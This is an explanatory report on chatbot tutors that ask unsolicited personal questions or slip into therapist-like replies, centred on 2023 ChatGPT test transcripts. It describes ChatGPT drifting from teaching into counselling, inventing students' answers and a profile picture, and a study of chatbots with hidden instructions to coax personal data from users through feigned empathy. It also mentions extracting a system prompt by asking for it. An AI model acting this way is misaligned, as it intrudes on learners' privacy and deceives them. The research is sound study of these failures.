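# Chatbot tutors that ask personal questions or reply like therapists

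## How does a chatbot come to play the part of a tutor?

A chatbot tutor is a computer program that teaches through written conversation. It explains a point, asks the learner a question and continues based on the answer. Developers long had to program the subject matter and most of the possible turns of the conversation by hand. With ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, a teacher could instead describe the lesson in ordinary English, and the chatbot would try to teach it. Koyuturk, Yavari and colleagues tried this in *Developing Effective Educational Chatbots with ChatGPT prompts* (2023) and found that ChatGPT sometimes asked unexpected personal questions or replied like a therapist.

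Nobody had written those replies in advance. A chatbot's replies depend on a model that developers trained in several stages, the text the model receives during the conversation, and, to some degree, chance.

### From predicting words to answering questions

A large language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to compute which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. In the first stage of training, developers run the model over a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but continuing a passage is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had gone through only this stage. Given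 the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continued it as the text of a web page, with George W. Bush's name followed by the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties.

The next stage, instruction tuning, applies the same calculation to different text. Developers collect requests paired with good replies and train the model to predict only the replies, so that it learns to produce answers rather than users' questions. According to Lambert, sets of as few as 10,000 human-written examples were the state of the art soon after ChatGPT came out. In an exercise he provides for readers, a small model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it answers the same prompts concisely and stops. A language model further trained in this way to follow written requests is called an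 instruction-tuned chatbot.

Instruction tuning presents one acceptable reply to each request. It is a poor way to convey that one acceptable reply is better than another, and a good deal of what people want from a conversation (tact, the right length) is of that kind. Developers therefore add preference tuning, which is training on people's ratings of replies. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give every reply a score *r*, in such a way that the difference between two scores predicts which reply people will choose:

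P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply about an 88 percent chance. The chatbot then generates many replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make the kinds of reply that score well more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes applying this method to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to produce InstructGPT. Raters found InstructGPT's replies more appropriate than GPT-3's, and it followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably. According to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4, Claude and Gemini have all had this type of training.

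Lambert says preference tuning most visibly affects style. He gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one first says that the situation sounds stressful and the reaction is normal, then suggests a practice run. Both contain usable advice. If raters regularly prefer the second, training will make sympathetic openings more likely, and they may also appear with users who aren't panicking. That last step is an inference, because Lambert's example only illustrates what style means. It includes no measurements and doesn't involve tutoring.

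### What the model receives, and what is left to chance

The model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so anything specific to that conversation has to reach the model as text. The software around the model joins all the messages into one long sequence, with a marker before each to show whose it is. The sequence ends with the marker for the chatbot's own turn, and the model continues from there. The first message is often a system prompt, which contains instructions from a teacher or a company. The chatbot receives it before the learner writes, and the learner usually does not see it. One of Lambert's examples describes the chatbot as friendly and tells it always to respond in the style of a pirate. This works without training a separate model, because the instruction makes pirate talk a more likely continuation as long as it stays in the text.

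The tutor's instructions may not stay in the text the model receives. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Koyuturk and colleagues worked with a maximum of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, and their software shortened the history whenever a conversation exceeded it. If the software cuts these instructions, the model continues the lesson without them. The remedy is to always keep the instructions and cut other messages instead. Later models accept far longer texts, so an ordinary lesson now fits easily.

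The last step in producing a chatbot's reply usually involves chance. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and by extension for every possible reply. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) formally describes a model as taking an instruction and producing a distribution over completions, which can be sampled any number of times. Chatbot software usually draws each token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. Suppose a learner writes that fractions make no sense, and the model gives (the figures are invented) 70 percent to replies that start explaining, 25 percent to replies that ask which step is unclear, and 5 percent to replies that ask how the learner feels about mathematics. The same prompt will eventually produce all three, but a teacher who tried it ten times would have about a 60 percent chance of never seeing the question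 about feelings. Each word also joins the text from which the model computes the next one, so two conversations that differ in their first sentence can become very different.

### A tutor made of instructions

This means a developer can turn a general chatbot into a tutor without further training. OpenAI did so with study mode, which it added to ChatGPT in July 2025. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing study mode* (2025), attributes the tutor's behaviour to custom system instructions that the company wrote with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts. The instructions are meant to encourage active participation, keep the mental load manageable and give learners feedback they can act on.

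The announcement does not include the instructions, but Willison (2025), in *OpenAI*, a blog post of the same day, quotes from what appears to be their full text, which he got by asking the chatbot for it. He tried several approaches and got the same result each time, which is decent evidence that the text is genuine, though the post includes no confirmation from OpenAI. In the prompt, the chatbot is told to be an approachable, warm and patient teacher who guides with questions, hints and small steps and never does the learner's homework. It is also told to get to know the user. If it doesn't know the learner's goals or school grade, it should ask about them before starting, and keep this light. If the learner doesn't answer, it should pitch its explanations at a tenth-grade student.

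So some questions about the learner are part of the tutor's design. The tutor uses intake questions at the start, such as one about school level, to adapt the lesson, and without them it would have to guess. Warmth is also part of the design, since this prompt explicitly includes an instruction to be warm.

Instructions are attractive because a company can rewrite them in an afternoon, whereas changing the model itself requires another round of training. OpenAI gave much the same reason, saying it could learn quickly from students' reactions, but acknowledged that the approach led to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes across conversations. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. The announcement gives no examples of the inconsistencies, so it doesn't show that the chatbot asked personal questions or offered counselling. Still, one would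 expect some inconsistency, because a system prompt makes teaching more likely but leaves other kinds of reply possible.

A lesson that runs on questions and hints also needs what dialogue researchers call mixed initiative, meaning that either side may ask, answer or change the subject. The user leads when a chatbot serves as a reference work, and the program leads in a quiz, while a lesson on fractions moves between the two. The tutor asks for the sum of a half and a third, the learner asks why one can't simply add the bottom numbers, and the tutor has to answer before returning to the sum. Koyuturk and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for conversations in which the student can give feedback and steer toward a topic. They note that the complexity of such conversations had kept most earlier educational chatbots to a course that the program controlled. The wider sense is more useful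 here because it includes the tutor's freedom to ask. A teacher who tells a chatbot to be interactive is requesting questions without specifying what they should be about.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, shows what a conversation looks like when nearly all the questions are personal. Many people regard it as the first chatbot, but Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research into how people and machines converse, and interpret or misinterpret each other, and did not set out to build a chatbot. The program had no fixed subject. It read its keywords and sentence patterns from a separate file called the script. The famous script, DOCTOR, produced a caricature of a Rogerian psychotherapist, the kind who mostly turns the patient's own statements into questions. Lane,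 Hay and colleagues (2025), who got an early version of the original code running again in December 2024, describe the script in *ELIZA Reanimated* as the part that determines ELIZA's personality.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scanned the typed sentence for keywords from a small dictionary (the largest Weizenbaum had tried held about 50) and picked the highest-ranked one. As it scanned, it swapped "I" for "you", "my" for "your" and so on. It then tried the patterns the script listed for that keyword until one fitted, and put part of the sentence into a ready-made reply template.

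In Weizenbaum's sample conversation with ELIZA, the user types "I need some help, that much seems certain." The program finds the keyword "I" before it reaches the comma, so it discards everything after the comma. It then changes "I" to "you", which leaves "you need some help". The first pattern under this keyword fits any sentence that contains "you" directly followed by "want" or "need", and it separates off whatever comes next, here "some help". The program adds those words to the pattern's first template, "What would it mean to you if you got", and prints "What would it mean to you if you got some help". For the next sentence of the same form, it uses the next template, "Why do you want", and after the last template it starts the list again. If a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a filler such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier.

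These steps don't depend on what help is or what it is for. If the user had typed "I need some help with fractions", the same rule would have produced "What would it mean to you if you got some help with fractions".

Weizenbaum chose the therapist's part for his program because a psychiatrist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a long boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" will assume that the doctor has some purpose in asking. Users of the program make the same assumption, and so supply the understanding it lacks. A teacher can't rely on students to do this. Weizenbaum himself, referring to teachers, remarked that the test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, and that keeping a conversation going proves little.

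When Koyuturk and colleagues likened some of ChatGPT's replies to ELIZA, they were describing the manner of the replies, not how the program produces them. ELIZA matched one sentence at a time against rules that a person had written, and with the DOCTOR script it could do hardly anything except hand statements back to the user. An instruction-tuned chatbot computes its reply from the whole conversation, using parameters that nobody set by hand, and it can also explain fractions. ELIZA's rules fully account for its questions, but ChatGPT's questions need a separate explanation even when the wording is the same.

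This report is about chatbot tutors that ask unsolicited personal questions or give counselling replies. An unsolicited personal question is one about the learner's life, feelings or identity that neither the instructions nor the next teaching step calls for. A counselling reply explores or soothes the learner's feelings instead of teaching.

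## What happened when ChatGPT was asked to teach interactively?

The evidence that ChatGPT asked personal questions or replied like a therapist while teaching comes mainly from one set of tests, which Koyuturk and colleagues described in June 2023. The team, most of whom worked in the psychology department of the University of Milano-Bicocca, was looking for prompts that would get ChatGPT to teach social media literacy (how social media work and what harm they can do). The planned lessons covered echo chambers (groups in which people meet only opinions like their own), fake news, cyberbullying, body image, the algorithms that choose what users see, and social and emotional skills.

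A question about self-esteem is close to the material in a lesson on body image. The appendix contains no lessons on other subjects, so the transcripts can't show whether ChatGPT would also ask students how they felt in a mathematics lesson, where such a question would be odd.

### How the team tested ChatGPT

The team built a website on which a teacher could add text, hidden from the learner, before the conversation, around each of the learner's messages and after the latest one. They planned to bring in students once a prompt had passed internal testing, then ask them whether the chatbot had sounded like an encyclopaedia or strayed from teaching. The 2023 results come only from the internal tests, in which the authors wrote the prompts and typed the learner's messages. They identify the software as "ChatGPT Mar 23 Version", which is a ChatGPT release and doesn't establish which model it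 used. They regenerated the reply to each prompt three times and reported the variations only if they found them interesting.

This is a sensible way to discover what can go wrong, but it can't show how often things go wrong. The paper doesn't give the number of conversations the team held or the number in which the behaviour appeared. It defines a response error rate, the number of incoherent replies divided by the total number of utterances, but the results include no value for it. The team chose the conversations in the appendix because it considered them the most relevant, so they aren't a fair sample. Four replies per prompt will also usually miss rare behaviour.

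The authors write that asking ChatGPT to be interactive "sometimes" led it to ask personal questions or reply like a therapist. They say one of the most surprising and frequent problems was that ChatGPT wrote the student's answers as well as its own part.

### The list of problems

The authors sorted what they saw into five groups.

| Group | Problems |
|---|---|
| Unnatural format | Bullet points; essays |
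| Interactivity | No questions; a block of questions, as in a survey; a fixed sequence |
| Limited coverage | Topics missing unless the user asked about them |
| Unreliable behaviour | Switches to a therapist in the style of ELIZA, an encyclopaedia or a programming assistant; personal questions; placeholders; invented student answers; unpredictable effects of small changes to the prompt, even a line break at the end |
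| Other | Cultural references unrelated to the lesson |

The appendix has no conversation under the heading "encyclopaedia", but several would fit there. When a tester asked ChatGPT to behave as a friend and talk about the drawbacks of social media, it produced seven numbered points. Asked in another prompt for an "educative conversation", it gave six points and asked no question. The tester then typed "it sounds awful". ChatGPT agreed that the effects could be significant and added five remedies, again without asking a question. That remark would have been an obvious opportunity for counselling if ChatGPT had tended to counsel users whatever they asked for.

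The evidence that ChatGPT switched to acting as a programming assistant is weaker. In the closest example, ChatGPT asked for the learner's name and then, without waiting for an answer, greeted the learner with a placeholder instead of a name. The authors suggest that the placeholder may come from programming examples in the training data and call it another possible switch of behaviour. But form letters also contain placeholders, and nothing else in the lesson resembles programming.

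The invented answers are much better documented. In one lesson ChatGPT asked the learner to name a factor that social media algorithms use, promised to wait, then wrote an answer itself and praised it. It did the same for two more topics in the same reply. In other lessons it gave praise without inventing an answer. One of these lessons came from a prompt that had worked well before, and the authors attribute the failure to an extra line break at the end. Replies also vary by chance, so a handful of attempts can't establish that the line break was responsible. The authors also write that spelling mistakes and small variations in the prompt produced very similar answers, which is hard to reconcile with their list's entry about small changes. They planned to test this formally in a later phase.

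### The therapist transcript

Only one conversation in the appendix has the label "therapist/Eliza style". It begins with a tester who wants to learn interactively about the negative aspects of social media and tells ChatGPT to include them in the conversation "by asking questions".

ChatGPT agrees and asks why the user is interested. That could be an ordinary question for a tutor, because a worried parent and a student with an exam need different lessons. But in the same reply, before explaining anything, it also asks whether the user has had bad experiences on social media or has seen other people struggling.

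The user answers that nothing bad has ever happened to them, but that they don't understand why some of their friends take social media very seriously. A teacher could build a lesson on that. ChatGPT replies that the first part is good to hear and the second is concerning. It asks whether social media can affect people's mental health, and whether the user has noticed changes in their friends' mood or behaviour.

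In the next message, the user writes that everybody is trying to show their best selves online and that people who don't talk in real life act like good friends there, which makes the user feel "a bit lonely". ChatGPT calls this a common experience and briefly explains that social media can create a false sense of connection. It could have stayed with that idea, which is part of the subject. Instead it asks whether social media can contribute to anxiety or low self-esteem, neither of which the user had mentioned, and whether the user has ever experienced them.

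The user then objects, asking how ChatGPT knows that the experience is common when the user's own friends say they don't feel that way and believe their connections are genuine. This is a good question for a lesson on media literacy because it asks for the evidence behind a confident claim. ChatGPT concedes that experiences vary with age, personality, social support and the type of social media, but says research has found that social media can contribute to anxiety, depression and low self-esteem in some people. It doesn't name any of this research, and such findings wouldn't show how common the user's loneliness is. This is still the most informative of its replies, but it too ends with a question, asking whether the user has noticed any of these effects in themselves or others.

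The user next mentions a friend whose breakup with his girlfriend was a surprise, because the couple seemed to be doing well. ChatGPT suggests that they may have had problems that didn't show on social media, and adds that couples' posts can create unrealistic expectations of relationships. It then asks whether the user has felt pressure to present a certain image. The user says yes, and that it is sometimes tiring to keep showing how much they are enjoying life.

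From here on the conversation is mostly about the user. ChatGPT says it can understand the tiredness, warns that the pressure can damage mental health, and asks how the user would feel after disconnecting for a while. The user doesn't know, and worries about losing friends. In its seventh and last reply, ChatGPT calls this worry understandable, recommends phone calls and meeting in person, and asks whether the user has considered setting boundaries, such as checking social media only at certain times of day. It ends that reply by asking how this might affect the user's relationship with social media.

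The seven replies contain fourteen questions. Three ask for the user's opinion about social media in general, and the other eleven are about the user or people the user knows. A tutor would normally ask some diagnostic questions to find out what the learner knows about the subject. The three general questions come closest, but they all begin with "Do you think" and invite a yes. None of the fourteen checks whether the user has understood an explanation.

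The label has some basis, especially for the last two replies, which respond to the user's tiredness and worry with sympathy and advice. The earlier replies are more mixed because ChatGPT, unlike ELIZA, kept adding information about the subject, and a reader might call those parts a rather personal seminar. The paper doesn't define what counts as therapist-like or say whether a second reader classified the conversation independently.

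A bigger difficulty is that the prompt never asked for a teacher. It asked for information, interaction and questions, and didn't specify what the questions should be about. Asking about someone's life is one way to include them in a conversation, so ChatGPT may have been complying with a vague request. This transcript is therefore not a clear case of role drift, in which a chatbot switches from the role it was asked to play to another without being asked to. The paper's abstract and that of the three-page version, which Koyuturk and colleagues published in the proceedings of a conference on computers in education, both describe a switch "from a teacher to a therapist", which makes the case sound clearer than it is.

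The user, a tester from the team, also supplied much of the emotional material. A comment elsewhere in the appendix shows a tester playing a "naive+novice user", so the loneliness may have been invented. A learner who answered the first question by asking how algorithms work might have had a very different lesson.

Still, the user's request explains the opening of the conversation better than the end, because the user asked for questions but never for advice on taking a break from social media or keeping friends. The authors considered the change a problem in a tutor, but thought such flexibility might sometimes be useful in a chatbot that accompanies people while they use social media.

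### Personal questions from a teacher

Two more conversations are categorized as personal questions. In one, the prompt asked for an explanation without bullet points and told ChatGPT to make it interactive by asking questions. ChatGPT replied with seven numbered questions, such as "Have you noticed the impact on mental health?", and followed each with an explanation. The questions are only loosely personal, since they are addressed to the user but serve as headings, and ChatGPT didn't wait for answers.

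The other conversation is more telling because the tester told ChatGPT to ask one question at a time, "like a teacher". ChatGPT explained that social media can be addictive, then asked whether the user had ever felt compelled to use it and how this had affected their daily life. The user admitted that they could not concentrate until they had checked a notification. ChatGPT thanked them for sharing and moved on to mental health. It asked whether comparing their own life with what they saw online had affected them, adding, "How did it make you feel, and how did you manage those emotions?" The user replied that everybody seemed to be a winner except them, and that their friends' perfect lives made them feel like a loser.

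ChatGPT thanked the user again and explained in two short paragraphs that people tend to show a filtered version of their lives. It then asked what precautions the user took to protect their privacy. The user wasn't cautious at all, so ChatGPT gave five pieces of advice and asked whether the user would follow any of them.

The authors comment that telling ChatGPT to act like a teacher didn't stop the personal questions. This is the study's best evidence for unsolicited personal questions, because the prompt described the kind of question to ask and ChatGPT could have asked plenty about the material, such as why a notification is so hard to ignore. However, "like a teacher" is a loose instruction, and some teachers do start from their students' experience.

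The conversation did not turn into counselling, however. ChatGPT went through a list of points and returned to it after each answer, even the user's unhappiest one. In the therapist transcript, the later questions instead followed from what the user had just confided. A chatbot can ask personal questions without counselling the learner, so a count of one behaviour doesn't measure the other.

### A question about a cat

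ChatGPT asked another personal question in a lesson the authors counted as a success. The prompt told it to address the user as Cansu, act as a teacher with a sense of humour, and ask a short question after each explanation. ChatGPT used posts about pets to explain that algorithms learn from what people like and share, and asked a question about this. It then added in parentheses that it loved the user's profile picture, and asked, "Is that your cat?"

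The prompt included no picture and didn't mention a cat. The example about pets and the instruction to be funny may have led to the remark, which could be read as a joke about how much platforms know about their users. Still, ChatGPT made up the picture and asked an unsolicited personal question. The user ignored the question, and the rest of the long lesson stayed on topic. The paper's evaluation describes the conversation as complete and interactive and doesn't mention the cat. Anyone who looked for personal questions only in the failed conversations would therefore miss this one.

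Some questions about the learner in the successful lessons were of a different kind. In another of these lessons, ChatGPT asked intake questions about the user's age, education and culture because the prompt had told it to.

### Later studies by the same group

The group then ran similar exercises with people outside the team. None of the three later papers on these exercises reports a chatbot replying like a therapist or asking unexpected personal questions. The studies were not designed to look for this, so the papers are weak evidence that such behaviour was rare or had disappeared.

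The earliest paper, *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (Theophilou, Koyutürk and colleagues, 2023), describes a two-hour workshop at a high school in Palermo. The 21 students, aged 16 to 18, had to get ChatGPT to act as a personal teacher on the basics of democracy and to alternate short explanations with questions. Rather than finding it too personal, five criticised a lack of warmth or naturalness. One mentioned "the little feeling in the replies" and another objected to answers out of an encyclopaedia. But these comments come from a questionnaire, and only nine students uploaded their conversations because of technical problems, so an odd personal question could easily have escaped notice. A chatbot also has less reason to bring up feelings when teaching democracy than when teaching body image.

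Ognibene, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Use me wisely*, collected 378 opening prompts from 63 adults who had used ChatGPT at most once or twice. The task was again to set up a personal teacher, this time on social media. The study did not analyse the chatbot's replies, so it can't show whether the behaviour recurred. People labelled a sample of 40 prompts, and only about a third of these told the chatbot to ask questions, which was the request made before the therapist transcript.

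*Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (Koyuturk, Theophilou and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the three studies and the closest to a repeat of the original tests. It analysed 642 conversations that 107 beginners held with ChatGPT between October 2023 and February 2024. Participants had to make ChatGPT act as a personal teacher on the threats of social media. They held three conversations, learned one of three ways of writing prompts, and then held three more. The largest group, 57 people, learned to give the chatbot a persona and have it ask them questions, and they asked for questions substantially more often after the training. The study's 4,536 messages should therefore include many requests like the one that preceded the therapist transcript.

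The analysis used categories such as factual questions, opinion questions and social conventions (such as greetings and thanks). The chatbot used social conventions more often than the learners did, but this politeness is little evidence of counselling. None of the categories separates a question about the subject from one about the learner's life. A judge model, GPT-4o, did most of the labelling, following written definitions. Its average accuracy against the experts' labels was 73 percent. Koyuturk and colleagues describe the dataset as public, so another team could search it for personal questions and counselling replies and count how often they occur, a figure missing from the 2023 study.

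A brief search of research papers found no independent case in another tutoring product, though news stories and product reviews may contain some. *EduWild* (2026) describes a related failure in chatbots set up by teachers and used in real settings. Some of these chatbots keep asking guiding questions when a student is clearly stuck or just needs a fact. In one example, a student gets five hints in a row about a definition they only need to look up. Such questions are unhelpful, but they are still about the subject.

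## When is a personal question or a sympathetic reply out of place in a lesson?

Good tutors ask about their students and respond to how they feel. A tutor who knows that a student missed a month of school can start further back, and it would be a mistake to keep teaching fractions while a child is crying. So a chatbot's question isn't a fault just because it is personal. Koyuturk and colleagues listed personal questions among ChatGPT's problems without defining them, and one of their successful prompts told it to ask for the learner's age and culture. Whether such a question belongs in a lesson depends on who wanted it, what the tutor does with the answer, what the answer could reveal, and whether the teaching continues.

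### Permission, use, sensitivity and return

Permission is the easiest thing to check. A teacher or company can request a personal question or forbid it. For example, the apparent prompt for OpenAI's study mode tells the tutor to ask for the learner's grade level. Learners can also give permission, for instance by asking for help with exam nerves. It makes sense to rely on instructions as much as possible, because people disagree about what an ideal tutor does. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) describes how Google's LearnLM team, which adapts language models for education, switched from training a model to tutor well in general to training it to follow teachers' and developers' instructions. The team considered it "prohibitively difficult" to define ideal tutoring behaviour. But instructions often don't cover personal questions or sympathetic replies, as with a bare request to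 be interactive.

When the instructions don't cover a personal question, it helps to consider whether the answer would change the next teaching step. If the tutor would continue the same way whatever the learner answered, the question does nothing for the lesson. In the 2023 tests, Koyuturk and colleagues found that ChatGPT adapted its explanations when a prompt had it ask for the learner's level of education, but that asking only for age was less effective. Age is no less personal than level of education, so it was the weaker question, at least for that version of ChatGPT.

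How sensitive a question is depends on what the answer could reveal and who might read it. A learner's school year reveals little, but an answer about health, religion, family or anxiety can embarrass or harm the learner if a classmate, a teacher or a company sees it, and a conversation with a chatbot usually leaves a written record. Sensitivity also depends on the learner's circumstances, so the wording of a question is a poor guide to it. "What did you do at the weekend?" is small talk to most children but a sensitive question for a child who spent the weekend at a parent's hospital bedside.

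The remaining consideration is whether the tutor returns to the subject, and how soon. This matters most for sympathetic replies. A tutor that spends one sentence on a student's frustration and then gives a hint is still teaching, but one that spends five messages on it probably isn't, unless the student asked for them.

A personal question isn't unsolicited, even if it's tactless, when the instructions request it or the next teaching step depends on it. Otherwise, the more sensitive the question is, the more harm it can do. Whether the tutor returns to the lesson helps to distinguish a stray question from role drift. For example, ChatGPT's question about the cat was odd, but the lesson then went on as before.

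Even when a tutor has permission to ask a personal question and uses the answer in the lesson, the result can be questionable. One prompt in the 2023 tests told ChatGPT to ask about the learner's culture and relate the lesson to it. A tester playing an eight-year-old girl said she was from Iran, and ChatGPT later gave advice on privacy settings for girls who wear the hijab, though she hadn't mentioned one. Koyuturk and colleagues thought the advice relevant given the political situation in Iran, but another reader might see a guess about a child's dress and religion based on her nationality.

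### Four kinds of question

Questions that look personal serve different purposes. Besides asking diagnostic and intake questions, a tutor may ask about the learner's experience to connect it with the topic. A tutor may also ask how the learner feels or felt.

Suppose a teacher tells a chatbot to teach fraction addition and ask one question at a time. The comparison below covers four invented questions from that lesson and two that ChatGPT actually asked in 2023.

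| Question | Permission | Use | Sensitivity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic: "Which is bigger, a third or a quarter?" | Requested | A wrong answer sends the tutor back to what the bottom number means | Very low | Never left the subject |
| Intake: "Which school year are you in?" | Not mentioned | Sets the difficulty | Low | Immediate |
| Experience: "When did you last share food equally with someone?" | Not mentioned | Supplies an example | Usually low | Once the tutor uses the example |
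| Feelings: "Does mathematics make you anxious?" | Not mentioned | Might change the pace | High for some learners | Depends on the next reply |
| 2023: "Have you experienced any negative effects of social media yourself" | Arguable, since the user had asked for questions | Could guide the choice of topic | Impossible to know beforehand | The lesson had not begun |
| 2023: "How did it make you feel, and how did you manage those emotions?" | Arguable, since the user had asked for questions "like a teacher" | Little visible effect | High | In the next reply |

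Hardly anyone would object to the question about a third and a quarter. Judges would be more likely to disagree about "Why do you keep getting this wrong?", which is also meant to find a gap in knowledge but invites the learner to talk about ability, effort or trouble at home. A tutor can usually get the same information by asking the learner to show their working.

Asking what school year a student is in makes sense in the tutor's first message but is strange by the tenth. A strict judge might reject the question even in the first message, because a sample problem would reveal more about the student's level and wouldn't make a student who is two years behind admit it. A more lenient judge could answer that a sample problem feels like a test to a student who has just arrived. Both have a point, and a teacher who cares which one the tutor uses can specify it in the instructions.

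Questions that invite students to use their own experience are harder to judge because the same kind of question can be harmless in one subject and intrusive in another. Sharing food is a safe topic for most learners, though not for one with an eating disorder, while a lesson on body image offers few topics that are as safe. ChatGPT handled this rather well in the lesson for the eight-year-old. To explain echo chambers, it asked whether she had ever seen a group of friends who all liked the same things. It then had her imagine that she followed only people who think pizza is the best food, and asked how that would affect her understanding of other food. The imaginary case teaches the same idea without requiring her to disclose anything about herself. Some teachers would still prefer the question about real friends, since students may care more about an example from their own lives.

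When a learner has just given up on three problems, the tutor could slow down without asking whether they are anxious, even though a yes might also prompt it to do so. The question is easier to defend if the learner has already mentioned being nervous, because it then responds to something they chose to share. "Which part feels hardest?" is a diagnostic question despite the word "feels", so searching transcripts for emotional vocabulary will also flag some good teaching.

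### The two questions from 2023

The question about negative effects of social media comes from ChatGPT's first reply in the therapist transcript. Judges who focus on the user's request for questions would probably accept it. A learner could also avoid revealing anything personal by answering only the second half, about other people struggling. But answers could range from wasted evenings to blackmail over a private photograph, and ChatGPT could not know which it would get. The timing seems the more serious problem. ChatGPT asked before it had taught anything, so the learner had no concept to connect the experience with. After an explanation of, say, how platforms hold people's attention, the same question would be an ordinary invitation to use experience, especially if it asked only about that effect.

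In the conversation where ChatGPT was supposed to ask questions like a teacher, it asked the question about managing emotions right after asking whether comparisons with other people online had ever affected the user. ChatGPT worded the follow-up as if they had, asking both how the user felt and how they coped. An honest answer about coping could involve drinking or self-harm.

A health teacher might defend this question on the grounds that coping with emotions is part of the subject. The team's planned lessons did include social and emotional skills, although this prompt asked only about the negative sides of social media. But even if the question was acceptable, ChatGPT made little use of the answer. It asked how the user had coped but never discussed that, and most of the short explanation it gave before moving on to privacy would have suited almost any reply.

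ChatGPT does well on return, though, because it was back on its list of topics within one message. This shows the limits of that criterion, since the return may have been too quick for a person who had just called themselves a loser. A tutor that opens a painful subject and then drops it can do worse than one that stays with it for another sentence.

### What a tutor gains by asking

Tutors who work with a student for months spend time on the relationship. Perczel and colleagues studied recordings from Polygence, where Perczel and Chow work. The company pairs school students with tutors who hold or are pursuing advanced degrees, for research projects that usually last four to six months. The researchers split the sessions of 195 completed projects into pieces of about five minutes and used software to group the pieces by activity. Building rapport, personal guidance and coaching accounted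 for up to 25 percent of the first session and up to 10 percent of the last.

This category covers more than sympathy. Personal connection accounted for 57 percent of it, encouragement and emotional support for 21 percent, advice on college and careers for 16 percent, and reflection and goals for the rest. If those shares were the same in every session, encouragement and emotional support would take at most about three minutes of the first hour and a little over one minute of the last. The shares probably vary, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that support is a brief part of a lesson that is mostly about something else.

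The figures also measure only how the tutors spent their time. Perczel and colleagues cite earlier research for their claim that the relationship between student and tutor is a key driver of effective teaching, but their own analysis doesn't test that claim or show that a chatbot could build the same kind of relationship. Rapport between people is mutual, and before training a chatbot on the transcripts, the team removed or reworded the tutors' personal anecdotes, which a chatbot couldn't truthfully tell.

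The case for asking about a student's background at the start is stronger. According to Perczel and colleagues, nearly all the human tutors checked a student's coding background before starting a coding project, and about 20 percent of these projects still had problems with scope or the student's skills. In simulated lessons, most of the general-purpose chatbots they tested checked only 50 to 80 percent of the time. A tutor that doesn't ask may set a project the student can't do.

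The team also devised a broader measure of how much a tutor finds out about a student. They extracted everything the student had revealed in the original conversation with a human tutor and counted that as 100 percent. Then they had a chatbot tutor talk to a simulated learner based on the same student and measured how much of that information the chatbot uncovered. Most chatbots scored between 40 and 45 percent, often missing facts such as the student's goals, motivation or coding skills. Even an excellent human tutor would score below 100 percent, since no two conversations bring out the same facts.

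On this measure, chatbot tutors' usual failing is asking too little about the learner. That is consistent with the 2023 observations, because a chatbot can fail to ask about coding skills and still ask how a student copes with envy. But the measure would do little to detect unnecessary personal questions. It gives credit for known facts about the student and, as Perczel and colleagues describe it, has no deduction for a question the lesson didn't need. If a student had happened to mention a divorce to the human tutor, a chatbot that asked about the student's family could gain credit for finding out. A fairer test would count only the facts that affect the teaching.

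Personal questions may also help by getting students to talk. Perczel and colleagues mention a randomised trial on the same platform in which an increase in students' share of the talking was associated with greater academic confidence and satisfaction. But a good open question about the subject also gets students talking.

### What people tell a chatbot that asks

The main argument for restraint is that people tend to answer personal questions. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 adults to chatbots that differed in their instructions and underlying language model. Participants could talk about whatever they liked, and the study did not examine tutoring. One group of chatbots had ordinary instructions. The others had hidden instructions to collect personal data in one of three ways.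 The direct version asked for it. Another helped with the user's request first, then asked. The empathetic version also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

More than 90 percent of the people who talked to the data-collecting chatbots disclosed personal data, compared with 24 percent of those who instead received a form offering a more personalised chat in return for their details. In the chats, people most often shared their age, hobbies and country, and less often their health conditions and income.

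The empathetic version obtained less personal data than the other two data-collecting versions, though still significantly more than the ordinary chatbots. The abstract nevertheless calls this social strategy the most effective. Participants saw the empathetic version as the least risky of the three, and they found its requests about as relevant and justified as those of the ordinary chatbots. They also seem to have lied to it less. Among 40 people whose false details the researchers could confirm, 33 had talked to the direct version or the one that helped first, and four to the empathetic one.

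A learner's comfort is therefore weak evidence that a tutor's question was appropriate. A student may answer a kindly worded question honestly, feel fine about it, and still have told a company something the lesson didn't need. The experiment can't show how often this happens in lessons. It used chatbots that deliberately sought personal data, and its participants were paid adults, whereas students might be warier or more obedient. Reassuringly, in about 85 percent of their conversations, the chatbots with ordinary instructions rarely asked for personal data.

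Personal details also make a chatbot's advice somewhat more influential. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 adults in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships. When the chatbot had access to details about the person, 77.7 percent later reported following its advice, compared with 73.6 percent when it didn't. This small increase might be welcome in a lesson if the advice is to practise fractions every day, but less so if the chatbot has strayed into advice about friendships, as ChatGPT did in the therapist transcript. The personal conversations also had no lasting benefit for well-being compared with a chat about hobbies, so a student who spends half a lesson on a personal conversation may gain little from it.

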